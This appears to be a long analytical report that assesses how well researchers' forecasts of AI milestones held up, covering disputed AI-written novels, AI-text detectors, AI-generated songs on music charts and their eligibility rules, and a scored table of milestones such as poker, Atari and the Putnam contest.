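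Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* impressed publishers much more. Fourteen of them bid for it, and an imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of over $2 million. On 29 July 2026, his agents told the publishers that they could no longer verify how the manuscript had developed, and he lost the deal. According to The Week, Falade says he used AI for research but not for the writing, and he believes the cancellation was racially motivated. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI wrote most of the book. If one did, the auction would be good evidence that AI can produce a commercial novel, because publishers bid that much only for books they expect to sell in large numbers.

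There was a similar dispute in Canada that autumn. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal dropped the prize-winning novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI markers in the metadata of some of his files. The publisher said it couldn't establish how he had used AI and that there might never be a definite answer. (Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in the subject.)

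*Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, is the case closest to the milestone. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, calls it the highest-profile independent bestseller of the past year. Wolfe first published it herself as a Kindle e-book. It spent months on the *USA Today* bestseller list, and in February 2026 Simon & Schuster paid seven figures for it and its sequel.

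On 27 July, the day before the hardcover came out, the *Atlantic* reported that *Daggermouth* was the most popular of the thousands of self-published books in which academics had detected substantial AI-generated text. Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI—and It Shows*, says that Simon & Schuster stood by the author, Wolfe. Warner, who runs a publishing house, adds that a publisher can hardly withdraw a book that is already in the warehouse, so its support may not mean it investigated and found nothing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) quotes a reviewer who objected that there was no proof and no admission from Wolfe, and that the researchers probably didn't know the genre.

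The hardcover entered the independent bookshops' list at number 10 for the week ending 2 August, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2026). It was number one in hardcover fiction on the *Publishers Weekly* list, according to WTOP News' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026).

The novel isn't among the visible top places on The New York Times' *Hardcover Fiction Bestsellers* (2026) for 9 August, but that list was too early to include it. The newspaper dates its lists well ahead, and Beaufort County Library's (2026) copy of the 29 November list is marked as updated on 18 November. By the same timetable, the 9 August list covered sales up to 25 July, three days before the hardcover came out, and the book's first week would have counted towards the 16 August list. A novel that outsold *The Calamity Club*, the previous *Times* number one, would very probably have made that list.

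If it did, whether *Daggermouth* meets the milestone depends only on who wrote it. The public evidence of AI writing comes from a detector.

### How far to trust a detector

Pangram's makers train it on human passages paired with AI-written passages on the same subjects, and on human passages that an AI has partly edited. They claim that it wrongly labels human text as AI-written 0.0041% of the time and misses AI text 0.34% of the time (Ronacher, 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*).

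Some independent evidence supports the low rate of false accusations. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a romance community moderator writing as VeryFinePrint (2026) ran many stories from the website Royal Road through Pangram, which flagged no AI in any that predated ChatGPT. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector didn't misclassify any of the human passages.

Other results are less reassuring. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer found that Pangram classed a 5,000-word essay of his, which he says he wrote without any AI, as entirely human. But it classed a 300-word section of the same essay as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram classed them as human.

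A detector also can't show what a person contributed. Ronacher notes that people who use a chatbot as a writing assistant often find their work marked as 100% AI, though they don't think of it as AI-written. A high score for a novel could mean that an AI invented and wrote the whole book, or that the author drafted every chapter and had an AI polish the sentences. Only the first would clearly meet the milestone. Drafts and notes are better evidence. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens said she had both when she was accused over *Wild Horse Country*.

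A low score may not mean much either. In the experiment with celebrated authors, Pangram caught 97% of the passages from models that were only given instructions, but just 3% of those from fine-tuned models, which readers liked best. Pangram might therefore miss a novel from a model fine-tuned to write bestsellers but flag one that a person wrote and then tidied with a chatbot.

### Has AI reached the milestone?

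Whether AI passes the feasible test depends on how much human help is allowed, which the survey question doesn't say. A well-funded lab could hire a few experienced editors for a year, fine-tune a model on successful thrillers, and generate hundreds of outlines and drafts. The editors could then choose the best draft and fix its plot, repetition and pacing. Readers already like AI prose, so a bestseller made with this much help is probably feasible now, several years before the date of about 2030 that researchers gave in 2023.

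It is much less certain that a model could do it without the editors. The blind tests show that AI can write a good page, and Hart's books show that it can produce 300 pages, but neither shows that it can keep a reader interested to the end. The disputed novels would help settle the matter if their authors had done almost nothing, but the authors say the opposite. A direct test would give readers unlabeled whole novels by people and by unaided current models, then record how many they finished and whether they would buy the next one.

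The ESPAI wording also accepts a short story, which is easier for a model to keep consistent. Some people allege that AI-generated prose won the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, though the Commonwealth Foundation denies it. But single short stories rarely become bestsellers, so it's unclear what "good enough" would mean for one.

The milestone does not appear to have been publicly achieved. Openly AI-written novels are on sale, and The Decoder describes one publisher, Future Fiction Press, that publishes only such books and puts a disclaimer on each one's Amazon page. There is no sign that any has come near the *Times* list. *Daggermouth* doesn't count while AI authorship is only suspected, however many copies it sells.

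This second test may stay unmet long after AI can pass the first, because authors have good reasons to hide their use of AI. The co-founder of Future Fiction Press says that AI romances sell well if the author hides the AI. Publishers increasingly treat their standard requirement of original work as a ban on AI text, and copyright doesn't protect AI-generated works. A writer who admitted to using AI could therefore lose the contract and the right to stop others from copying the book. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test whether readers would still prefer the AI's passages if they knew AI had written them. Bransford suspects that readers will eventually stop caring whether a writer used AI, which would leave authors with less to lose by admitting it.

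An undisclosed AI novel could therefore already have been on the list. If its author revealed this in 2032, forecasters could conclude that the milestone had been feasible by 2026, but under the 2019 survey's wording it would not have been both achieved and made public until 2032.

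## How close AI is to a hit song

In the summer of 2026, a song that seems to be mostly AI-generated reached number 58 on the *Billboard* Hot 100, 18 places short of the US Top 40. The song was "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. No AI-generated song appears to have gone higher on that chart by the start of December, though one had topped a major Korean streaming service.

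### How the Hot 100 measures an audience

"US Top 40" most naturally means the first 40 places of the Hot 100, *Billboard* magazine's weekly ranking of the most popular songs in the United States. The ranking combines streams, radio audience and sales, using data from the company Luminate, according to Exame's *Qual a música mais ouvida da semana?* (2026). *Billboard* gives each of the three its own weight and doesn't publish the whole formula.

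*Billboard*'s charts give a paid stream more weight than a free, ad-supported one. In January 2026, *Billboard* cut the ratio between the two from 3 to 2.5 (Relix, *Billboard Charts to Increase Streaming Weight in 2026*). YouTube thought free streams still counted for too little and stopped supplying its data. The charts will include YouTube views again in January 2027, according to XXL's *YouTube Views Will Count Toward Billboard Charts Again in 2027* (2026). Songs played mostly on YouTube were therefore at a disadvantage in 2026.

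American Songwriter's *Ella Langley Just Did Something No Artist in Billboard Hot 100 History* (2026) reports that Langley's number one song, "Choosin' Texas", had 19 million streams, a radio audience of more than 57 million and only 3,000 sales in one week in November. Few people still buy songs, so a song needs very few sales to rank on a chart that counts only downloads.

Breaking Rust, an AI-created country act, reached number one on one of these charts, *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales, in November 2025 with "Walk My Walk". Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) mentions estimates that the song sold about 3,000 copies. At the usual price of $1.29 or less, that many downloads cost under $4,000. A year later, the country's most popular song sold about as many copies, but millions of people also listened to it without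 buying it.

"Walk My Walk" was ahead of "Choosin' Texas" on the download chart, according to The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart*. But Langley's song went on to spend 30 weeks at the top of the Hot 100, and Breaking Rust's never came close to the top. Thubron reports in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one* that Breaking Rust had 1.6 million official American streams when it entered *Billboard*'s Emerging Artists chart at number nine. "Choosin' Texas" had 12 times as many in its November week.

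### How a generator makes a song

Suno and Udio, the best-known companies that sell song generators, don't publish their full designs, but research systems such as OpenAI's Jukebox show the general method. Engineers first train one neural network to compress recordings into codes and another, the decoder, to turn the codes back into sound. Meta's MusicGen, released in 2023, replaces the 32,000 audio samples in each second with 200 codes. A four-minute song then needs 48,000 codes instead of almost eight million samples, which makes it much easier for a model to learn how a whole song fits together.

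The engineers then train a larger model on many recordings, along with descriptions of them and often their lyrics. It learns which codes tend to go with a phrase such as "slow piano ballad" and how voices sing particular words. After that, a song takes about five steps:

1. The user describes the style and either supplies lyrics or lets a language model write them. Labels mark the verses and choruses.
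2. A text network converts the description and the lyrics into numbers that the main model can use.
3. The main model generates the codes. Some models predict them in order, as a language model predicts words. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise across the whole song and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the text.
4. The decoder turns the codes into audio.
5. The user listens, then keeps the song, asks for another version or replaces a section.

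In most of these systems, the codes contain the melody, the singing, the instruments and the sound of the recording together, so the model doesn't need a separate voice program to sing the tune. Producing the complete audio file that the surveys asked for is therefore no longer an obstacle.

Current generators are also much faster than Jukebox. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) says that full tracks take seconds and cites Suno's claim of 7 million songs a day, from a pitch deck that *Billboard* obtained.

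### Can listeners tell?

In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos ran the best-known listening test. Music Times reports that 97% of listeners could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music in the blind test.

The survey suggests that most people can't reliably recognise AI music, but it doesn't show that they are wrong 97% of the time. Someone who guesses about a single song will be right half the time, so the 97% presumably includes people who got some songs right and others wrong. If people had to label every song correctly, 88% of guessers would fail with three songs and 97% would fail with five.

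*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a more informative experiment. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one made by AI and one by an independent artist on the website Jamendo, and tried to tell which was which. They did no better than chance when the researchers paired songs at random, but they could tell the difference when the two songs were very similar. Signs of AI, such as a synthetic-sounding voice or a repetitive structure, are probably easier to notice when the songs don't also differ in other ways, as a folk song and a dance track do.

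How human an AI song sounds depends heavily on the generator. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people who knew nothing about the composers gave 1,026 ratings of how human 76 AI songs sounded. The 38 songs from Suno averaged 3.64 and the 38 from Stable Audio 2.88, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Swing and soul got the highest ratings and dubstep the lowest, but the differences between genres weren't statistically significant overall. Every song was AI-generated, so the ratings don't show how human recordings would have scored.

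*Melody or Machine* (2025) did include human songs. Visitors to a website compared two songs without knowing their origin, and the researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Songs from Riffusion and Udio ranked above the human ones for realism. Songs the researchers made with Suno scored 1,014, while Suno songs from an older collection scored 902. With that gap, the higher-scoring set would win about two comparisons in three. The visitors probably weren't typical listeners, though, and the song they found more realistic isn't necessarily the one they enjoyed more.

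These tests show that poor sound quality no longer keeps AI out of the charts, but a hit needs much more than good sound. Almost none of the songs people make reach the Top 40, even though most of them sound human. The Jamendo songs weren't hits, so matching them only puts AI level with ordinary independent music. Charts depend on whether people choose to play a song again, which none of these experiments measured.

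Listeners have not often chosen AI songs. By late 2025, Deezer was receiving up to 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music Times. But Thubron reports that such music accounted for only 0.5% of Deezer's streams in June 2025, and that about 70% of those streams were fraudulent, generated by bots to earn royalties. Those figures predate all the hits below.

### The songs that charted

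| Act and song | Best reported position | When | What people and AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet, several songs | 3 on *Billboard*'s Hot Gospel Songs | Autumn 2025 | Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics; AI made the music and voice |
| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | 1 on *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales | November 2025 | AI voice; the credited songwriter may not exist |
| Jacub, "Jag vet, du är inte min" | 1 on Spotify in Sweden | January 2026 | Partly AI-made, with an AI-created singer |
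| IngaRose, "Celebrate Me" | 1 on iTunes, in the US and worldwide | April 2026 | AI-generated; human share unclear |
| Josh Fawaz, "Like a Prayer" | 2 or 4 on Australian charts | 2026 | Madonna's song, with AI vocals and drums |
| Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" | 58 on the Hot 100 | Summer 2026 | Disputed |
| Meomuru, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | 1 on Korea's Melon Top 100 | Autumn 2026 | Two producers wrote the lyrics; AI made the melody, arrangement and vocals |

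*Billboard* had counted at least six AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts by early November 2025 (Moderelli, 2025, *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*). Most were on small charts. Mixmag Asia gives Xania Monet's position on the gospel chart. A small label, Hallwood Media, signed her creator, a poet from Mississippi, for a reported $3 million (TRT World, *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*). IngaRose topped an iTunes chart (Pulse Nigeria, 2026, *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart*), but that chart also measures purchases, so the same caution applies to it as to Breaking Rust.

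The Korean case is much more impressive because Melon is one of the country's main streaming services. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* reports that the song held first place for three days against girl groups with devoted fans. It had spread on YouTube, where people used it as background music for short videos. The two men behind it, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Seong-hyeok, had written ballads for established singers. A chart covering a few days on one service is narrower than the Hot 100, and American radio stations might have ignored such a song. Still, a large mainstream audience chose to listen to a tune and a voice generated by AI.

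An AI voice did well on Australian radio too. The Legal 500's *Human Creativity Over AI-Generated Recordings* (2026) reports that Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" became the most-played song on the country's commercial stations. Sources differ on its chart peak, perhaps because they refer to different charts. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, gives number two on the Top 20 Australian singles chart, while Mondaq's *Supporting ‘Human Artistry’* (2026) gives number four on two charts. Madonna's version was already a hit in 1989, so the cover's success is not evidence that AI can compose a hit.

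### Who made "Rubberz"?

Fenix Flexin already had an audience as a member of the rap group Shoreline Mafia, and the independent label Empire released the song. Listeners began to suspect AI when he shared snippets before the release. He said he had put on a fake British accent and recorded the song like all his other music.

In late July, the producer Medasin posted a video arguing that the software Treblo had generated the whole song. According to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026), he reproduced the vocal style with Treblo, showed the program reusing lyrical ideas from the song, and pointed out that one snippet's filename contained "Sonauto", the program's former name. The company behind Treblo then released a detector for the program's output, and the detector labelled the song "Very likely Treblo". The company says the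 detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000.

Treblo benefits from its association with a hit, and nobody independent seems to have verified that error rate. But the filename and Medasin's demonstrations support the same conclusion. In August, the rapper acknowledged the use of AI. XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’* quotes him as saying that AI had nothing to do with the recording process and that he hadn't known about the app until after the mixing.

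Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* calls "Rubberz" the first fully AI-generated track on the Hot 100, but "fully" goes beyond what Fenix Flexin admitted. All the musicians who spoke to POW for *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer* (2026) believed that he had used AI, but they disagreed about how much. Treblo's detector can't determine how much he used, just as Pangram couldn't for the novels.

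### Charts that exclude AI songs

Chart organisations have begun to bar the kind of song that would meet the milestone. Sweden's official chart excluded Jacub's song in January 2026 (Milmo, *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts*, 2026). On 29 July, the three major record companies and several independents proposed that charts admit AI-assisted tracks but not entirely AI-generated ones (Complete Music Update, *Record labels come together to propose rules*, 2026). They also wanted to require that the tracks be made with legitimate AI tools and labelled.

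The next day, IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced principles for its network of official charts. The principles exclude purely synthetic songs and songs from unauthorised AI models, and also target fraudulent streams.

ARIA (2026), the Australian industry body, applied the principles to its charts from 31 August. To qualify, a recording now has to be "substantially human made". According to Mondaq, AI may not produce the lead vocal or the key instrumental parts, but it can make minor additions or help with mastering. ARIA can remove a song retrospectively and ask for a number one award back. The Meomuru ballad would be ineligible because its lead vocal is AI-generated.

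Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises chart rules on AI for covering the recording but ignoring AI-assisted songwriting. ARIA's definition of an AI-assisted track does require a human writer, but ARIA relies on artists to answer questions about their use of AI. If an AI wrote a song for a person to sing, nothing in the audio would reveal it. The song could chart, but it wouldn't meet the milestone, which requires the AI to produce the recording too.

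*Billboard* doesn't seem to have adopted a general ban. DJRobBlog, a personal blog about the charts, says *Billboard* kept one song off the Hot 100 in late 2025 even though it had earned enough points and no formal rule excluded it. The blog's guess is that the chart is for human artists, but "Rubberz" appeared on it the following summer, even after the accusations became widely known. A ban would now be easier to enforce. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) reports that Luminate has built a system to flag AI-generated songs and plans to show the flags to its customers.

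### Has AI reached the Top 40 milestone?

A Top 40 song is probably feasible for AI now, at least two years earlier than researchers forecast in 2023. Treblo had only four people when "Rubberz" charted, according to Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce*, and the ESPAI test is whether one of the best-resourced labs in the world could do it. Such a lab could train a generator on licensed hits, produce thousands of songs and test snippets of the most promising ones on social media. Choosing among songs also takes much less time than choosing among novels, since one person can listen to 200 three-minute songs in ten hours.

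The main reason for doubt is that the most successful AI songs had human help. "Rubberz" had an established rapper, a label and months of controversy to draw attention to it, and professional songwriters made the Korean ballad. Publicity shouldn't count against AI, since human hits need it too and the question is only whether the song is good enough. Professional judgement matters more, because it's much less clear that AI can make a hit if nobody may choose among the outputs or write the lyrics. Suno users make 7 million songs a day, and very few are songs anyone else wants to hear, though most of these users presumably aren't trying to write a hit.

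The 2019 survey required the milestone to be achieved and made public, which has not happened. The best position found for an AI song on the Hot 100 is number 58, and "Rubberz" had slipped to 66 by 7 August. It is hard for a new song to climb the chart at the end of the year. According to 24 Chasa's *Ела Лангли постави рекорд с 30 седмици начело на класацията „Хот 100* (2026), six of the ten most popular songs at the start of December were old Christmas songs.

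If *Billboard* copies the Australian rule, an openly AI-generated song won't be able to enter the Top 40. As with novels, meeting the milestone would then depend on somebody hiding the use of AI and admitting it later, so the lack of a Top 40 entry in 2030 would be weak evidence about how well AI composes.

Even a number one hit might not resolve the question, because it leaves open how much people may help. On a natural reading, the Korean ballad would have qualified if it had reached the American Top 40, because the AI made the melody and the recording, and composers often work with someone else's lyrics. A stricter reader could object that a pop song includes its lyrics. Fawaz's cover wouldn't qualify on either reading. "Rubberz" might, depending on details that only its makers know.

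### Imitating a particular artist

In 2023, researchers expected AI to reach the other song milestone, a convincing imitation of an artist such as Taylor Swift, by 2028. That milestone doesn't involve a chart, so marketing and eligibility rules don't matter.

The listening tests above don't settle this, because listeners judged whether a song was made by a human, not whether it was Swift's. Her fans know her voice, phrasing and the kinds of stories she tells, so they would notice errors that a casual listener would miss. *Echoes of Humanity* gives some reason to expect this, since its listeners did better when they could compare a song with a closely similar one.

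AI can already imitate a singer's voice. In 2023, an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI versions of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, and many listeners found it convincing. But Ghostwriter had written and performed the song himself before software changed the voice. "Rubberz" has the opposite limitation, because critics heard it as an imitation of the Smiths but didn't mistake it for a lost Smiths recording.

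Public generators are a poor guide to how well AI could imitate a particular singer, because companies such as Suno try to block requests that name an artist. A lab with permission could train a model on every recording and unused take by one singer. Fine-tuning on a single author's work worked well for prose. It is therefore very likely feasible to make a song that most casual listeners would mistake for the singer's own, and it may be feasible to fool devoted fans.

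This would be fairly easy to test. An artist could provide ten finished but unreleased songs, and a lab could generate ten more without hearing the artist's. Fans would then listen to all 20 and say which were the artist's. If they did no better than chance, the AI would have met the milestone, at least for that artist.

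## How forecasts for the other milestones turned out

Zhang and colleagues published dates for 20 of the milestones forecast in 2016. By the mean probabilities method, researchers gave 15 of them an even chance of becoming feasible before December 2026. AI can probably now do nine of the 15 and apparently can't do four, while the evidence on the other two is unclear. That is close to what the forecasts implied, because some milestones should arrive after their 50% year. But researchers made large errors on individual milestones, expecting robots too soon and advanced mathematics far too late.

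### The count in January 2022

Zhang and colleagues were the first to check the forecasts. They compared the number of milestones AI had publicly reached by 1 January 2022 with the number the forecasts implied.

| Survey | Milestones the forecasts implied | 95% interval | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 (poker and Atari) |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 (Atari) |

The intervals come from a simulation. Each milestone's combined curve gives a probability that AI would have reached it by that day. For the 2016 forecasts, this was about two-thirds for Angry Birds, a little over half for poker and roughly 5% for Atari. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer uses these probabilities to randomly mark each milestone as reached or not, then counts the ones reached. The spread of these counts shows how much the number could vary if the forecasts were right. The average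 count is the sum of the probabilities, so the simulation is needed only for the interval.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither count differs significantly from the forecast, but their test can detect only AI moving faster than forecast, not slower. The p-value for 2016 is 0.95, which is the share of simulated totals of two or more. Because only two milestones were reached, the share of totals of two or fewer is more relevant, and the published dates suggest it is about one in six. The version labelled two-sided also gives 0.95, because it compares absolute values and a count is never negative.

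The simulation also treats the milestones as independent. If one general advance brought several of them forward together, the totals would vary more and the interval would be wider.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on how the forecasts are combined. The figure of 3.92 comes from median parameters. With mean probabilities, the published dates imply about seven milestones by January 2022, and a count of two would make the forecasts look clearly over-optimistic.

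However, two is probably too low a count for the 2016 survey, because it asked what would be feasible. Zhang and colleagues say that some of the language milestones may already have been feasible, but that nobody they knew of had tested recent models on them. Writing simple Python code is even more likely to have been feasible, since Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on computer code and released in 2021, could write a sorting function from a short description. Adding that task and the two about recognising unfamiliar objects, which were probably feasible too, would bring the count to five.

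The total number of milestones reached can also match the forecast even when the individual forecasts are wrong. AI reached the Atari milestone, which had a forecast probability of about 5%, but failed at Angry Birds, where the forecast probability was two-thirds.

### Atari, poker and Angry Birds

The Atari milestone requires AI to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, learning each one from scratch. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Atari's console had hundreds of games, so counting this as "all" is slightly generous. Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames of practice on a skiing game, or some 40 years of play at normal speed, but the milestone sets no limit on practice.

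The 2016 respondents expected this milestone five or six years later than it happened. The median answer in the fixed-probabilities half was ten years, and the median respondent in the other half gave a 50% chance within ten years, so both halves pointed to 2026. The mean probabilities method gives 2025. The median parameters method gives late 2033, more than 13 years after the milestone was reached, but that date misrepresents the respondents' answers.

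The 2019 respondents did less well than their date of 2023 or 2024 suggests, because most answered only five or six months before the announcement. The corrected questionnaire closed about two weeks before it. Of the 15 people in the fixed-years half who forecast Atari, at least half gave it a chance of 10% or less within a year.

The poker forecasts were more accurate. In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published results from Pluribus, a program that had beaten top professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em. The 2016 forecast was mid-2021 by median parameters and early 2020 by mean probabilities. The median answer in the fixed-probabilities half was three years, almost exactly right. The milestone was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Pluribus never entered a tournament, but luck affects tournaments so much that beating professionals over thousands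 of hands is better evidence of skill.

In both surveys, Angry Birds had the earliest date of all the milestones that the two had in common: 2020.6 in the first and 2022.8 in the second, by median parameters. (The paper's supplement gives the first date as 2010.6, six years before anyone made the forecast. This must be a misprint, since the main text and the table both have 2020.6. The same passage gives 2024.1 as the 75% date for 2016, where the table has 2022.7, so it seems to repeat the 2019 figure.)

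In 2019, the median answer in the fixed-years half was a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players at this game within one year and a 90% chance within five. AI still doesn't appear to have done so, although the 2019 curve would by now put the chance above 95%. Respondents seem to have judged how hard the game was without considering whether any well-funded lab would work on it, even though the 2019 question was about actual achievement.

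AI came close to reaching the StarCraft milestone, though a yes-or-no count doesn't show this. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best players in 2022 or 2023, depending on the method. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but it didn't beat the best, and DeepMind then moved on to other projects.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar problem with fixed deadlines. If someone thinks an event will probably happen by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, right-or-wrong scoring counts the forecast as wrong, although it was only a week off. Measuring the error in years avoids this.

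### The list in December 2026

The forecast years below all use mean probabilities. The status column gives the date when public evidence first showed that AI could probably do the task, so AI may have been able to do it somewhat earlier. "Too late" means the forecast date fell after the event.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | Status | Best evidence | Error in years (2016; 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
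| Poker | 2020 | not asked | Met, July 2019 | Pluribus beat top professionals | 1 too late |
| Atari | 2025 | 2023 | Met, March 2020 | Agent57 beat human scores on 57 games | 5 too late; 3 too late |
| Simple Python code | 2025 | 2028 | Met, 2021 | Codex wrote such functions on request | 3 too late; 6 too late |
| History essay | 2026 | 2026 | Met, 2023 | GPT-4 earned the top grade on a school history exam | 3 too late; 3 too late |
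| Translation | 2024 | 2026 | Probably met, 2023 | Chatbots translate fluently between the major languages | 1 too late; 3 too late |
| Transcribing noisy speech | 2024 | 2025 | Probably met, 2023 | OpenAI's Whisper matched or beat human listeners | under 1; 1 too late |
| Voice acting | 2025 | 2023 | Probably met, 2024 | Microsoft's VALL-E 2 matched human recordings | 1 too late; 1 too early |
| Finding a serious software flaw | not asked | 2025 | Met, November 2024 | Google's AI agent found one in widely used software | under 1 |
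| Putnam contest | 2050 | 2032 | Met, late 2025 | AI solved every problem in that year's contest | 24 too late; 6 too late |
| Publishable theorems | 2060 | 2042 | Probably feasible, 2026 | AI proved open conjectures | about 34 too late; about 16 too late |
| Winning a top hacking contest | not asked | 2028 | No known win | | not yet due |
| Folding laundry | 2022 | 2026 | Apparently unmet | Robots fold clothes, but slowly | at least 5 too early; at least 1 too early |
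| Assembling any LEGO set | 2025 | 2027 | Apparently unmet | Robots have built only simple structures | at least 2 too early; only just due |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2022 | Apparently unmet | No known win over the best players | at least 7 too early; at least 5 too early |

The forecast for the Putnam contest had the largest error that is beyond serious dispute. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen them. The start-up Axiom largely removed that doubt by producing computer-checked proofs for all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest, though it finished some of them after the human entrants' time was up. In 2016, the median fixed-years respondent had given this milestone a 5% chance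 of being reached within ten years, and it was reached in nine and a half.

It is much less certain whether AI has met the milestone for publishable theorems, which requires it to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with them too. By early 2026, AI systems had solved several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some with little human help, but mathematicians pointed out that many of these were fairly easy and that few people had tried them. The systems have kept improving, so a well-funded lab could probably meet the milestone now. Public confirmation will come late, though, because top journals often take more than a year to review a paper.

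GPT-4's history result came from the American Advanced Placement exam, which includes essays. In a more realistic test at the University of Reading, researchers submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students got. The milestone also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016, that meant software that looks for copied text, and freshly written AI prose generally passes it. Someone who counts modern AI detectors as plagiarism detectors could reasonably give a later date.

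Some of the other successes look easier on a close reading. The translation milestone only requires AI to match a bilingual person with no skill at translating. Quicksort, the sorting method named in the Python milestone, appears in many textbooks, so Codex may have partly reproduced it from its training data.

"Probably met" may be generous for voice acting. The milestone requires that an expert listener be unable to tell the AI's recording from an actor's, but the VALL-E 2 tests in the table used short clips of ordinary reading, which are easier to match than a long dramatic scene would be.

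The forecast for finding a software flaw was the most accurate in the table. The 27 people who answered in 2019 collectively gave an even chance that AI would do this by the start of 2025, and Google announced its result two months before that date.

It may never be clear whether AI has met the hacking milestone, which is for an autonomous system to beat the best human team in the finals at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. An autonomous system entered in 2016 and came last. AI has improved so much at hacking since then that a win may already be feasible. But the human team must make no substantial use of AI tools, and strong teams now have good reason to use them.

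For laundry, the main obstacle is speed. The robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, who needs only seconds for a shirt. In 2022, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, several times the previous best. More impressively, newer robots can take a tangled pile from a dryer and fold many kinds of clothing, but no public demonstration appears to have matched a shop worker's pace. Someone who just wants laundry folded at home might reasonably say that AI can already do it.

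Most of the tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 are too recent to score. Grace and colleagues expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs, could probably do both by 2025 or 2026, so those forecasts look two or three years too late.

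### Why the early successes mislead

In the table, the forecasts for the nine milestones from 2016 that AI has met or probably met were eight years too late on average. Even if this average contained no mistakes, it would be misleading as evidence that experts are too cautious, because it leaves out any milestones that AI meets later than forecast, which can't be scored yet.

Suppose experts expect four milestones in 2030, and they actually arrive in 2022, 2026, 2034 and 2038. The early and late errors cancel, so the forecasts have no bias. At the end of 2026, however, only the first two milestones have happened, eight and four years early. Someone who scored only those two would conclude that the experts were too cautious by six years on average. The other two errors could not be measured until 2034 and 2038.

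The same thing happens with the real list. The laundry error is at least five years and grows by a year every year, but an average of completed milestones excludes it until a robot does the job, while already including the 34-year error for theorems. The average also depends heavily on the large errors for the two mathematics milestones, and falls to about two years without them.

News coverage probably makes this worse. Reporters are more likely to write about an AI that does something decades early than about a robot that still can't assemble a LEGO set. People who know the surveys only from the news will have heard mainly about the forecasts that were too late.

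### The milestones that have come due

A fairer test is to take every milestone that experts gave at least a 50% chance of happening before December 2026, whether or not AI has reached it, and count how many AI has reached.

If the forecasts are accurate, about half of the milestones whose 50% year has only just passed should have happened, and a larger share of those whose 50% year passed long ago. Interpolating between the published dates gives each milestone's probability of having happened by now, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number that have happened.

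| Forecasts | Due by December 2026 | Met or probably met | Apparently unmet | Unclear | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, mean probabilities | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | about 9 |
| 2016, median parameters | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | about 6.5 |
| 2019, mean probabilities | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | about 7.5 |

The researchers did well on this test, and if anything they were slightly too optimistic. The unmet milestones from 2016 are laundry, LEGO, Angry Birds and StarCraft. Those from 2019 are the same, except that finishing open-world video games faster than the best human players replaces StarCraft. The unclear cases are telephone banking and explaining moves in computer games. Companies already use AI to talk to customers, but the telephone banking milestone requires that it annoy them no more than human staff do, and there seems to be no good measurement of that.

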